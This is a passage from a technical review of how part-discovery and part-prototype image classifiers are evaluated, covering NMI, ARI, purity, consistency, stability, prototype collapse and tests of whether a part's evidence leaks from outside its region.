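### Two ways of grouping the same points

Normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measure how well two groupings of all visible keypoints in the test set agree. One grouping is by annotated part y, and the other is by the learned part c that covers each keypoint. With masks, each grid cell on the object takes the place of a keypoint.

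NMI rests on entropy, H, which measures how uncertain a label is. In bits, it is the sum of −p·log₂ p over the label's possible values. The mutual information I(y; c) is the amount by which knowing the learned part reduces uncertainty about the annotated part. NMI divides it by the average of the two entropies:

NMI = 2 · I(y; c) / (H(y) + H(c))

Take eight keypoints, four on heads and four on wings. One learned part covers the four heads, and two others cover two wings each.

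- Half the keypoints are heads and half are wings, so H(y) = 1 bit.
- The learned parts have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so H(c) = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits.
- Knowing the learned part settles whether a keypoint is a head or a wing, so the mutual information is the whole of H(y), 1 bit.
- NMI = 2 · 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.80.

The Rand index (RI) counts pairs of keypoints. The groupings agree on a pair if both put the two keypoints together or both keep them apart. ARI then subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

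ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

- Eight keypoints form 28 pairs. The annotation puts 12 of them together: six pairs of heads and six pairs of wings. It keeps the other 16 apart.
- The learned parts put 8 pairs together: six pairs of heads and two pairs of wings. The annotation also puts all 8 together.
- The learned parts keep apart all 16 pairs that the annotation keeps apart. The groupings therefore agree on 24 pairs, and RI = 24/28 = 0.857.
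- If the learned parts kept their sizes but received keypoints at random, one would expect 12 · 8/28 = 3.43 pairs together in both groupings and 16 · 20/28 = 11.43 apart in both. The expected RI is 14.86/28 = 0.531.
- ARI = (0.857 − 0.531) / (1 − 0.531) = 0.70.

If a single learned part covers all eight keypoints, H(c) and the mutual information are both 0, so NMI is 0. The learned and annotated groupings agree on 12 of the 28 keypoint pairs, the number expected by chance for a single group, so ARI is also 0.

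Foreground purity uses the same counts. For each learned part, it takes the number of cells that fall on its most common annotated part, then adds these numbers and divides by the number of annotated cells on the object. The table compares the measures on the example, treating the eight points as equal cells of one image.

| Learned parts | NMI | ARI | Foreground purity | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
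| One for heads, one for wings | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| One for heads, two sharing the wings | 0.80 | 0.70 | 100% | 0.75 |
| Eight, one for each point | 0.50 | 0 | 100% | 0.25 |
| Two, each with three points of one kind and one of the other | 0.19 | 0.13 | 75% | 0.60 |
| One for everything | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

Cutting the bird into single points is useless as an explanation, yet it gets a perfect score for foreground purity and half the maximum score on NMI. This problem also arises in practice for methods with large dictionaries. When Pardyl and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 1,024 to 8,192 concepts, foreground purity on PartImageNet rose from 81.5% to 85.5%, while mean IoU fell from 35.9% to 33.4% and the concepts covered the same part less consistently across images. Each setting was run only once, but purity rose and mean IoU fell with every increase in dictionary size.

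ARI and NMI have the opposite fault, because they penalise splitting an annotated part into several learned parts even when the split may be harmless. For example, one learned part could represent folded wings and another spread wings. Pardyl and colleagues therefore also report versions of both measures that first relabel each concept with its most common annotated part. This raises both scores to 1 in the second row of the table, but also in the third, so these versions share the weakness of foreground purity.

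### The number of parts and the detail of the annotation

The published scores depend heavily on how many parts the network learns. CUB has 15 keypoints, so a network with four parts must assign some keypoints to the same part and cannot reach an NMI or ARI of 100%. The table gives the approximate maximum scores, which assume that all 15 keypoints are equally common, alongside PDiscoFormer's scores as listed in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

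| Learned parts | NMI, ceiling | NMI, PDiscoFormer | ARI, ceiling | ARI, PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67% | 58.1% | 35% | 25.1% |
| 8 | 86% | 69.9% | 65% | 42.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 73.4% | 100% | 55.8% |

PDiscoFormer's NMI rises as it gets more parts, but falls as a share of the attainable maximum, from 86% with four parts to 73% with 16. Xia and colleagues' network, MPAE, learns parts without labels by filling in hidden patches of an image. Its ARI of 33.7% with four parts is low, but close to the best possible. Networks should therefore be compared only at the same number of parts.

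More parts do not always raise the scores. On PartImageNet, going from 25 to 50 parts raised the NMI of a PDiscoFormer with a frozen backbone from 43.4% to 44.5% but lowered its ARI from 62.8% to 57.9%.

Merging annotations changes the scores just as much, even though the network stays the same. Suppose a researcher merges CUB's 15 keypoints into seven regions, six with two keypoints and one with three. The NMI ceiling for four learned parts rises from 67% to 83%. The score of a network that separates all 15 keypoints perfectly falls from 100% to 83%, because separating keypoints within the same region now counts as an error.

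Merging annotated parts is often reasonable. Pardyl and colleagues merged the left and right versions of each part when computing purity, and few people would object to a wing part that covers both wings. Zhang and colleagues went further and reduced each animal to four or five parts, counting the beak and eyes as part of a bird's head. With parts this coarse, a filter that responds to the beak in some images and the eye in others stays within one annotated part, while a filter that always responds to the beak may fail to match any part, because the beak is too small a share of the merged head to reach an IoU of 0.2.

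Some learned parts match no annotated part at any level of detail. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) notes that a filter may represent a piece of a named part or the joint between two parts. Because the annotators separated the neck from the body, a learned part that always covers the place where they meet has a low IoU with both, and its keypoints may be split between them.

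PartImageNet adds a further complication because it labels a bird's head and a snake's head separately. Suppose a dataset of birds and cars has four equally common labels: bird head, bird wing, car body and car tyre. A network that covers every bird with one part and every car with another has not divided any object into parts, but its NMI is 0.67 and its ARI about 0.5 because it separates birds from cars.

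An experiment by Xia and colleagues suggests that this happens in real networks. When they removed the loss that encourages MPAE to split objects into distinct parts, NMI on PartImageNet with eight parts rose from 33.5% to 55.7%, and ARI rose from 65.1% to 76.5%. But the parts became coarser, and in some cases the network outlined the whole object. With 50 parts, the average number found in an image dropped from 9.3 to 3.9, while both scores rose slightly. Xia and colleagues kept the loss despite the lower scores, which seems right.

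One remedy is to report the score a method could get from the kind of object alone. Pardyl and colleagues did this for their test of finding the same part in other images. A ranking based only on which part labels tend to occur together, which on PartImageNet mostly depends on the kind of object, put the right part first 43.9% of the time. DisParQ did so 79.7% of the time, so the kind of object cannot account for its whole score. A similar baseline would make NMI and ARI on PartImageNet easier to interpret.

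### Predicting keypoints from part positions

Keypoint regression tests how well the positions of learned parts predict the positions of annotated keypoints. For each image, researchers compute the centroid (the average position) of every part map. On the training images, they fit a linear model that predicts each keypoint's coordinates from all the centroids. On the test images, they measure the distance between predicted and annotated keypoints and divide it by the size of the object or image. The average, in percent, is the normalised mean error (NME), and lower is better.

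A low error shows that the part maps move with the bird, but not that each map covers one part. Suppose a network learns only two parts, the front half and the back half of the bird. Both are very impure, but their centroids give the bird's position, direction and approximate length, from which a linear model can estimate the positions of the beak and tail well. Even a single part covering the whole bird would give a lower error than one that sometimes falls on the background. A low error is especially easy to achieve on faces, where the distances between eyes, nose and mouth vary little.

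In the CelebA results that Xia and colleagues compile, error and NMI rank two networks in opposite orders. With four parts, Huang and Li's network does better than PDiscoNet on error (8.8% against 11.1%) but worse on NMI (56.7% against 76.0%). The same happens with eight and 16 parts.

Errors from different papers may also be in different units. The original PDiscoFormer evaluation divided the error by the size of the bird's bounding box, and Xia and colleagues list PDiscoFormer's errors on CUB as between 5.7% and 7.4%. Pardyl and colleagues divided by the size of the image and got 2.87%. They also gave the linear model the area of each part map, and let it use up to 512 concepts where a method had that many. A regression with hundreds of inputs can predict the beak's position even if no single concept locates it.

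### Keypoints, masks or neither

Keypoints can show that a learned part usually falls on the beak, but not where the part ends. On CUB, a part map that covers the beak and a patch of sky gets the same NMI and ARI as one that stops at the beak's edge, because the sky has no keypoint. Keypoint scores also depend on where the annotators put their points. CUB has many on the head, so confusing the crown with the forehead can lower the scores more than outlining the body inaccurately.

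Keypoints can be a poor test of learned parts when there are very few of them, as in CelebA, which has five per face. Xia and colleagues argue that five are too few to reflect MPAE's better outlines of the face. A part on the chin or forehead may contain no keypoint. In one setting, MPAE used some of its eight parts for sunglasses and hands, and its NMI fell from 59.6% to 25.5%. Those parts are easy to recognise, but they left fewer parts to divide the face, which is the only region with landmarks.

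Masks let researchers check a part's outline, so they are the better choice when users will see that outline as the explanation. Their main drawback for scoring is that large parts dominate the score. If an animal's body takes up 90% of its area, one learned part that covers the whole animal has a foreground purity of 90%. Small parts can also disappear when researchers reduce masks to a grid, since each cell takes the label that covers most of it. Grid resolution affects the results in other ways too. When Pardyl and colleagues trained and scored DisParQ on a 16 by 16 grid instead of a 32 by 32 one, foreground purity fell by 6.6 points, with almost no change in classification accuracy. Keypoints are often enough for large parts on a single kind of object, but masks with scores reported separately for each part are safer for small parts or a mixture of objects.

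Many datasets have no part annotations, including Stanford Cars, Stanford Dogs and Oxford Flowers, three common tests of fine-grained classification. On these, Pardyl and colleagues report only classification accuracy and, for the cars, people's ratings. Accuracy is a poor substitute for comparison with annotated parts. On PartImageNet, when they limited DisParQ to four concepts per image instead of 16, accuracy rose by half a point while mean IoU dropped from 35.9% to 20.6%.

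Researchers who have a dataset without part annotations can still annotate a small sample. To estimate how often a learned part lands on a car's headlight, they need only mark the headlights in 100 images chosen at random from those in which the part is active. If the true share is 70%, the estimate will usually be within nine percentage points. Choosing at random avoids the bias of looking only at the strongest matches. Without any annotation, researchers can still check overlap and coverage, and whether part maps follow the object when the image shifts or turns. A part that fails these checks is probably bad, but passing them does not guarantee that people would recognise the part.

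## Checking that a part stays the same across images

Purity uses only a prototype's ten strongest matches, so it can miss a prototype that moves from the beak in one photograph to the foot in another. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) proposes two scores that use every test image of the prototype's class. Consistency is the share of prototypes that land on the same annotated part in nearly all of those images. Stability is how often a prototype stays on the same parts in a noisy copy of the image.

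### The consistency score

The calculation for one prototype has five steps:

1. Take a test image of the prototype's class, enlarge the grid of similarities to the size of the image, and find the highest value.
2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point.
3. For each of CUB's 15 annotated parts, record a 1 if its keypoint lies inside the box and a 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat this for all test images of the class and average the records. The result is 15 shares, one for each annotated part.
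5. Call the prototype consistent if its highest share is at least 0.8.

The network's consistency is the percentage of its prototypes that pass.

Suppose a species has ten test photographs, and the box contains the belly keypoint in seven of them, the breast in five and a wing in two. The highest share is 0.7, so the prototype fails and adds nothing to the score. If the box contained the belly in eight photographs, the prototype would pass and count as much as one whose box contained it in all ten. Seven would be enough if the threshold were 0.7.

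Whether a prototype near the threshold passes is partly luck, because CUB has only about 30 test photographs per species. A prototype that lands on the belly 75% of the time in the long run has about a 35% chance of passing on 30 photographs, and one that lands there 85% of the time has about a 15% chance of failing. These errors partly cancel out over hundreds of prototypes. But the score also doesn't reflect how far a prototype falls below the threshold, since highest shares of 0.79 and 0.1 both count as zero.

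The box is large, about a third of the width of a 224-pixel image and five times the area of the 32-pixel window used for purity. If the breast keypoint had been in the box in eight of the ten photographs, the prototype would have passed the test for the breast, even if the box's centre moved between breast and belly.

The score can also be too strict. The published formula averages over all test images of the class, including those in which the annotated part is hidden. If the tail is out of view in three photographs out of ten, a prototype that finds it whenever it is visible scores 0.7 and fails. CUB also marks left and right wings separately. A prototype that always finds the nearer wing may score about 0.5 for each, and it will pass only if some other keypoint, such as the back, usually falls inside the box. Prototypes on the head pass more easily because many keypoints lie close together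 there.

### The stability score

To measure stability, Huang and colleagues repeat the first three steps on a copy of each test image with added random noise, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2. They then compare the two lists of annotated parts inside the box. If the lists are identical in six images out of ten, the prototype scores 0.6. The network's stability is the average score of its prototypes, with no threshold. They also tried adversarial noise, computed to disturb the prototypes' similarity maps, and report similar results.

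The lists have to match exactly, so a shift of a few pixels can count as a failure. For example, if the box contains the belly and breast before noise is added and only the belly afterwards, the prototype counts as having moved.

A more serious problem is that two empty lists of keypoints also count as a match. A prototype that responds to the sky has no keypoint in its box before the noise is added and probably none afterwards, so it looks perfectly stable. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues, who form prototypes by clustering patch features, suggests that this matters in practice. When they removed the constraints on the clustering, accuracy fell to 9.25% and consistency to 4.1%, but stability was still 75.5%. High stability is therefore weak evidence of a good prototype unless consistency is also high.

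### What the networks score

Huang and colleagues tested five existing networks on CUB and one of their own, which later papers call EvalProtoPNet. The table gives the range of results across five convolutional backbones. ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several pieces that can move relative to one another, and TesNet pushes the prototypes of each class towards being at right angles to one another in feature space.

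| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 | 68.7–73.2 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 | 78.0–80.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 | 78.4–82.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 | 77.9–83.3 |
| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 | 81.4–84.8 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 | 82.5–86.5 |

On every backbone, at least two-thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes failed. To show how little a few chosen pictures reveal, the paper compares two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo from the same network. One stays on the head, with a share of 0.97, while the other moves between wing, belly and feet. The paper reports the second prototype's highest share as 0.33 in one place and 0.13 in another, but both values are far below the threshold.

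Huang and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. First, deep layers of a backbone do not preserve where in the image a feature came from, so a strong match at one location may reflect a part somewhere else. Second, ProtoPNet's training penalises matches with other classes. A prototype for a chipping sparrow's wing has to match that wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow, so training may push the prototype towards something other than the wing. EvalProtoPNet includes changes to address both problems, and each change raised consistency on all five backbones.

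They also conclude that consistency and accuracy are correlated. More accurate networks generally had higher consistency, species with more consistent prototypes were easier to classify, and both measures rose during training. These correlations don't show that either depends on the other, since better training could improve both. Later results with stronger backbones also weaken the link. Zhu and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with a DINOv2 backbone that reached 88.2% accuracy, though only 1.3% of its prototypes were consistent.

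Tomczyk and colleagues more recently compared vision transformer classifiers on CUB. ProtoPFormer and ProtoViT adapt prototypes to transformers, "clustered prototypes" is the network of Zhu and colleagues, and IsoPartFormer, Tomczyk and colleagues' own network, processes each part separately. The last column, distinctiveness, measures how little the parts overlap; the calculation is below.

| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | Distinctiveness (%) |
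|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2.5 | 54.6 | 64.5 |
| ProtoPFormer | 23.4 | 68.0 | 79.2 |
| ProtoViT | 30.0 | 71.5 | 89.5 |
| PDiscoFormer | 49.2 | 70.9 | 94.8 |
| Clustered prototypes | 63.0 | 79.3 | 93.1 |
| IsoPartFormer | 67.8 | 93.4 | 92.7 |

The top three networks use DINOv2 and the other three use a much smaller transformer, so the backbone probably accounts for some of the gap. It cannot account for all of it, because ProtoPNet stays below 5% even with DINOv2. IsoPartFormer's 4.8-point lead over clustered prototypes is harder to interpret, because the main version of IsoPartFormer uses a far larger DINOv2 model than its competitors do.

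Scores from different papers cannot safely be compared. ProtoPNet's consistency on CUB is between 0.8% and 4.8% in Zhu and colleagues' results, between 15.1% and 31.6% in Huang and colleagues' results, and 56.0% in *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The difference between transformer and convolutional backbones may explain the gap between the first two. The third figure is harder to explain. Jia and colleagues also give consistency scores for Stanford Cars, which has no part annotations, so they must have calculated at least those scores another way. Their scores are best compared only with one another.

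Two groups that test the same network under similar conditions can get similar results. The network with clustered prototypes has a consistency of 66.4% in its original paper, with five prototypes per class, and 63.0% in the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues.

### Prototype collapse

A network could get a perfect consistency score by putting all ten of a species' prototypes on the head. This failure, in which a class's prototypes concentrate on the same region, is called prototype collapse.

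ProtoPNet's cluster cost does little to prevent two prototypes from settling on the same part. If a species is easiest to recognise by its head, a second prototype can lower the loss by moving to the head as well.

Jia and colleagues argue that the underlying cause is the usual classification loss. They start from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after a network already classifies its training images correctly, the features of images in one class move closer to the class average. Jia and colleagues apply this to the features of individual patches. If every patch of a clay-coloured sparrow ended up with nearly the same feature vector, then every prototype of that species would fit best at that vector. The ten prototypes would become copies of one another, and the matrix of prototypes would have rank one. Adding a penalty for similar prototypes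 may not help, because the classification loss can outweigh it.

The argument explains why prototypes might become similar, but it assumes that what holds for whole images also holds for patches. Neural collapse concerns the last layer, where a network usually has one feature vector for the whole image, so a patch of beak and a patch of tail need not end up with the same features. If they did, a prototype would match every patch equally well, and its strongest match could fall anywhere on the bird. Instead, researchers observe several prototypes matching the same region most strongly. This fits better with a partial version of the argument, in which the prototypes become similar but the patches stay different enough for one region to match best.

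Jia and colleagues prevent the prototypes of each class from becoming copies of one another by forcing them to have length one and to be at right angles to each other throughout training. The set of all such arrangements is called a Stiefel manifold. Without this constraint, consistency on CUB fell from 76.8% to 65.0% and accuracy from 88.4% to 85.2%. The constraint is evidently useful, but the experiment is only indirect evidence about collapse, because consistency does not measure whether prototypes overlap.

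Prototypes at right angles can still land on the same spot. In two dimensions, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, and a patch with the features (0.7, 0.7) matches both equally well. *OPAL* measured how often this happens with a score for spatial collapse:

collapse = 1 − (number of different peak locations − 1) / (number of prototypes − 1)

With five prototypes, the score is 0% if they all peak in different cells of the feature grid, 75% if all five peak in just two cells, and 100% if they all peak in the same cell. OPAL's prototypes are always at right angles to each other, but without competition for locations their average score on CUB was 77.3%, so five prototypes typically shared about two cells. With competition at each location, the score fell to 1.7%. Jia and colleagues also add a penalty for overlapping similarity maps, which suggests that they did not expect right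 angles to be enough.

### Distinctiveness and comprehensiveness

Counting different cells is a crude measure, since two neighbouring cells on the head are treated as different locations. Zhu and colleagues' distinctiveness score instead measures how much the matched regions overlap. For each test image, they centre a box on the strongest match of each prototype of the correct class. They compute the IoU of every pair of boxes, average over the pairs and then over the images, and subtract the result from 1.

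Three prototypes form three pairs. If two boxes coincide and the third overlaps neither, the IoUs are 1, 0 and 0, and distinctiveness is 67%. If the first two are instead offset by half a width, their IoU is 1/3 and distinctiveness rises to 89%.

Duplicates lower the score less as the number of prototypes grows. Suppose a class has ten prototypes in five pairs, with both members of each pair in the same place. Every prototype has an exact duplicate, but only 5 of the 45 possible pairs overlap, so distinctiveness is again 89%. The score also depends on box size, because smaller boxes overlap less. Zhu and colleagues use a quarter of the image size for their main results and also check other sizes.

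Their results show that consistency and distinctiveness are only weakly related. All the networks in this table use the same DINOv2 backbone on CUB.

| Network | Prototypes per class | Consistency (%) | Distinctiveness (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 5 | 1.3 | 12.0 | 88.2 |
| ProtoPool | 3 | 29.8 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 3 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 89.7 |
| EvalProtoPNet | 5 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 90.1 |
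| Clustered prototypes | 5 | 66.4 | 94.5 | 90.8 |

With three prototypes per class, EvalProtoPNet has good consistency, but its prototypes mostly overlap. ProtoPool's prototypes are well spread out but do not stay on the same parts across images. Accuracy differs by only 2.6 points across the table and does not reveal either problem.

Prototypes scattered over the background can also get a high distinctiveness score, so Zhu and colleagues add a comprehensiveness score, which requires an outline of the object. They rescale each prototype's similarity map to run from 0 to 1 and keep the area above a threshold. They combine the areas for all the correct class's prototypes and compute the IoU with the area inside the object's outline. If a bird covers 100 grid cells, and the combined area includes 60 of them and 20 cells of background, comprehensiveness is 60/120, or 50%.

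A single prototype that covers the whole bird would score 100%, so comprehensiveness cannot replace distinctiveness. Rescaling also makes every map reach 1 somewhere, so a prototype that matches nothing in the image still contributes the area around its closest match. The score also depends on the threshold, since a lower one enlarges every area. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, ProtoPNet had very low comprehensiveness, and TesNet scored highest among the earlier networks.

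Distinctiveness and comprehensiveness together cannot replace consistency. Five prototypes could cover the bird without overlapping in every photograph, yet each could mark a different part of it from one photograph to the next. Judging whether a network has a reliable set of parts requires all three scores from the same trained model.

### When another model supplies the parts

Among the methods compared in *OPAL*, LucidPPN, a part-prototype network that separates colour from shape, has the highest consistency. It scores 71.2%, against 50.5% for OPAL and 49.8% for PIP-Net. *OPAL* notes that this may be because LucidPPN trains with part masks from PDiscoNet, which tie its prototypes to particular parts of the object.

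This makes the score partly circular. If training rewards a prototype for responding inside PDiscoNet's head region, high consistency shows that the prototype learned to do so and that PDiscoNet's head region is fairly regular. It is much weaker evidence that LucidPPN's own way of classifying leads to consistent parts. PDiscoNet learns from class labels rather than CUB's keypoints, which limits the circularity. But the PDiscoNet paper evaluates its parts by their agreement with those keypoints, so a network that copies the parts probably has an advantage on any keypoint-based score.

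PIP-Net may have a similar advantage on stability, where it leads the same comparison with 89.7%. Its pretraining rewards assigning the same prototype to a patch in two altered versions of an image, which is close to what the stability score tests. PIP-Net may really have learned to ignore small disturbances, but the score is weaker evidence about disturbances unlike those in training. LucidPPN's masks do not seem to give it this advantage, since its stability is only 66.3%.

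Helping a network locate the object can also raise consistency, even when no other model supplies parts. Zhu and colleagues remove background patches before they form prototypes. When they skipped this step, consistency fell from 66.4% to 28.4%. *OPAL* and Jia and colleagues both crop photographs to a human-drawn bounding box, which gives a network some of the same information.

Two checks would show how much of LucidPPN's consistency score comes from the PDiscoNet masks used to train it. Researchers could calculate consistency for PDiscoNet's own part maps, with the same box and threshold. If PDiscoNet also scores about 71%, LucidPPN's consistency probably comes from the masks. Researchers could also retrain LucidPPN with masks from a worse part-discovery model and see whether its consistency falls. For cropped photographs, a useful baseline is a fake prototype that always responds at the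 centre of the image, since a 72-pixel box there may often contain the same part of the bird's body.

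## Testing whether a part's evidence comes from its own region

To detect leakage, researchers have to change the image or restrict the network's access to it, then check whether the evidence credited to a learned part also changes, because measures of the part's location cannot detect leakage.

### Why the highlighted region can mislead

ProtoPNet draws a highlighted region by enlarging its grid of similarities with cubic interpolation, as *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) describes. This calculation uses only the similarities and their positions in the grid, so ProtoPNet would highlight the same square whether the backbone computed the matching feature vector from the pixels in that square alone or from the whole image.

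In most networks, the feature vector depends on much more of the image than the square. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) presents an algorithm that computes the exact receptive field of every unit in a network. Of the backbones it evaluates, VGG19 has the smallest receptive fields on average, and even those cover about 70% of the image. In a vision transformer, self-attention allows each feature vector to depend on the whole image.

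*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme et al., 2023) proposes more accurate pictures that keep only the 2% of pixels that matter most to a similarity score. These pictures can reveal that a "beak" prototype responds to the tail, but they don't change what the prototype responds to.

### Early doubts about ProtoPNet

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the patches it scores as similar also look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people also get similar scores from the model. They tested each requirement with one experiment.

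In the first test, they took a photograph in which a head prototype correctly matched the bird's head, and searched for noise that would make it match another place, such as the stomach. The search adjusted the pixels in 40 steps to raise the similarity at the new place and lower it at the old one. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, which is too little for people to notice. They attacked the five most active prototypes in each of 200 correctly classified photographs, and counted an attack as successful if at least one prototype's match moved. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0% with a ResNet-34. In the examples they show, the network still classifies the species correctly, but the explanation points to the wrong part of the bird.

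The result is stronger evidence about similarity than about leakage. Hoffmann and colleagues added noise only to the patches involved in the matches, so the pixels at the new location did change, though invisibly. A network that computed every feature from a single small square might fail the same test. Training the network on deliberately disturbed images lowered the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy by about 20 points.

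The second experiment used JPEG compression, which leaves faint blocky traces in an image. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of CUB's 200 species at random, heavily compressed the photographs of those species, and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. They then tested it twice, first with the same species' photographs compressed and then with the original photographs.

| Backbone | Accuracy, same species compressed (%) | Accuracy, original photographs (%) |
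|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the compressed half. With ResNet-34, accuracy on that half must have fallen by about 72 points. The network had evidently learned to narrow down the species from compression traces, yet its explanations showed heads and wings as usual. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed half of all training images, regardless of species, the gap between the two tests shrank to less than two points.

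A user of such a network would have been badly misled, but again not necessarily about location. The traces are present both inside and outside the highlighted wing, so the network may have relied on a property of the wing's pixels that no one would think of.

### Changing only the pixels outside the region

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, test only where a prototype's evidence comes from. For each CUB test photograph, they find the most active prototype and draw a box around the top 10% of its enlarged similarity map. They then search for small changes to the photograph that lower the prototype's highest similarity, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, but leave every pixel inside the box untouched. If the evidence came only from the box, changes outside it would not lower the similarity.

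Sacha and colleagues report four measures:

- **Location change** is 1 minus the IoU of the boxes drawn before and after the attack.
- **Activation change** is the share of the prototype's highest similarity that the attack removes. A fall from 4 to 3 is 25%.
- **Rank change** is the number of additional prototypes from other classes that now score higher than the attacked one.
- **Accuracy change** is the drop in classification accuracy, in percentage points.

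The table gives their results for four networks with a ResNet-34 backbone, averaged over three training runs.

| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 | 23.7 | 13.5 | 76.4 → 68.2 |
| TesNet | 16.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 81.6 → 75.8 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 | 80.8 → 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 | 6.5 | 12.7 | 82.5 → 70.4 |

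With a ResNet-34 backbone, ProtoPNet's strongest prototype lost almost a quarter of its similarity on CUB and 28.4% on Stanford Cars, although nothing inside its box had changed. With VGG16, the loss on CUB was 7.0%, which Sacha and colleagues attribute to VGG's narrower receptive field. That fits the idea that evidence from outside the box enters through the receptive field, although the two backbones differ in other ways too.

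The benchmark shows that pixels outside the box can change the score. It does not measure how much they contribute in an ordinary photograph, because the attack uses the most damaging change it can find, and such changes hardly ever occur by chance.

The activation change also depends on how a network converts distance into similarity. ProtoPNet's formula is steep for close matches. If the squared distance rises from 0.02 to 0.04, the similarity falls by 17%, from 3.93 to 3.26. TesNet instead projects each patch's features onto the prototype. It remained just as robust when Sacha and colleagues trained it without its special losses, so they suspect that its similarity function is responsible. TesNet's low activation change therefore doesn't prove that its features are more local than ProtoPNet's.

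The benchmark follows a single prototype per photograph, so it can also miss changes elsewhere in the explanation. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) applied it to newer networks, including InfoDisent, which adds a prototype layer to a frozen backbone. For InfoDisent's strongest prototype, the activation changed by only 0.11% and the box by 0.37%, but the network's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 67.2%. About 14 more prototypes from other classes overtook the attacked one, so pixels outside the box must have strongly affected them.

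ProtoViT seemed fairly robust in the same comparison, where its activations changed by 2.9% and its accuracy fell by 2.6 points. But it lost nearly all its accuracy in a harsher test, described below.

### Reading one part's attributes from another part

The metonymy experiments of Aniraj and colleagues test the backbone itself, by checking how well one part's features predict another part's attributes.

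The test takes the part maps of a PDiscoFormer and computes each part's features in two ways. Late masking runs the whole photograph through the backbone, then averages the patch tokens under the part's map. Early masking blocks self-attention between parts in every layer, so a part's features depend only on its own patches. The backbone stays frozen in both cases.

For each learned part, they then train a linear classifier to predict all the local attributes in the dataset, such as "has a hooked bill" or "has blue wings". They score it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the classifier ranks images that have an attribute above those that lack it. The part specificity of the head is the score on head attributes for learned parts that match the head, minus the average score on those attributes for the other learned parts. For example, if the matching part scores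 0.40 on head attributes and two other parts score 0.39 and 0.37, which average 0.38, the part specificity of the head is 0.40 − 0.38 = 0.02. The overall part specificity is the average over all annotated parts.

A low specificity score does not prove leakage, because the parts' attributes may actually be correlated. If black-headed birds usually have black wings, one can predict the head's colour from the wing alone. Early masking shows how high specificity could be without leakage for the same images, parts and backbone.

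| Backbone | CUB, late masking | CUB, early masking | CelebA, late masking | CelebA, early masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINO | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |

Early masking raised the specificity of every backbone, by about threefold on CUB and tenfold on CelebA according to the paper. The CUB figure is on the high side, since the ratio is 3.7 for DINOv3 but only 1.2 for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches. On CelebA, the ratios in the table range from 4 to 15.

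The CelebA results are more convincing than the bird results. Wearing a hat has little to do with smiling, so the features of the mouth should predict a hat poorly, and with early masking they do. With late masking, specificity is about as low on CelebA as on birds, whose head and wing colours are much more closely related, so correlated attributes cannot explain the low specificity on CelebA.

Backbones trained on tasks that should encourage local features only narrow the gap. SAM, which was trained on outlined objects, scored 0.094 on CelebA with late masking, about a third of what other backbones scored with early masking. On CUB it scored 0.017, lower than any other backbone in the table.

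#### Chest X-rays

Part specificity requires each attribute to belong to one known part. "Hooked bill" does, but a finding such as fluid or a lesion may appear in different places in different patients. For such findings, Aniraj and colleagues use the most predictive part overlap. For each X-ray that shows a given finding, they take the learned part whose classifier gives that finding the highest score and check whether the part touches the area that radiologists outlined. If it does in 53 of 100 X-rays, the overlap is 0.53.

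The experiment used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, with outlines that radiologists had drawn for a small subset. RAD-DINO, a backbone trained on chest X-rays, had an average overlap of 0.53 with late masking and 0.62 with early masking. DINOv3's averages were 0.49 and 0.57. A doctor who looked at the highest-scoring part would therefore often look in the wrong place, though somewhat less often with early masking, which processes each part alone.

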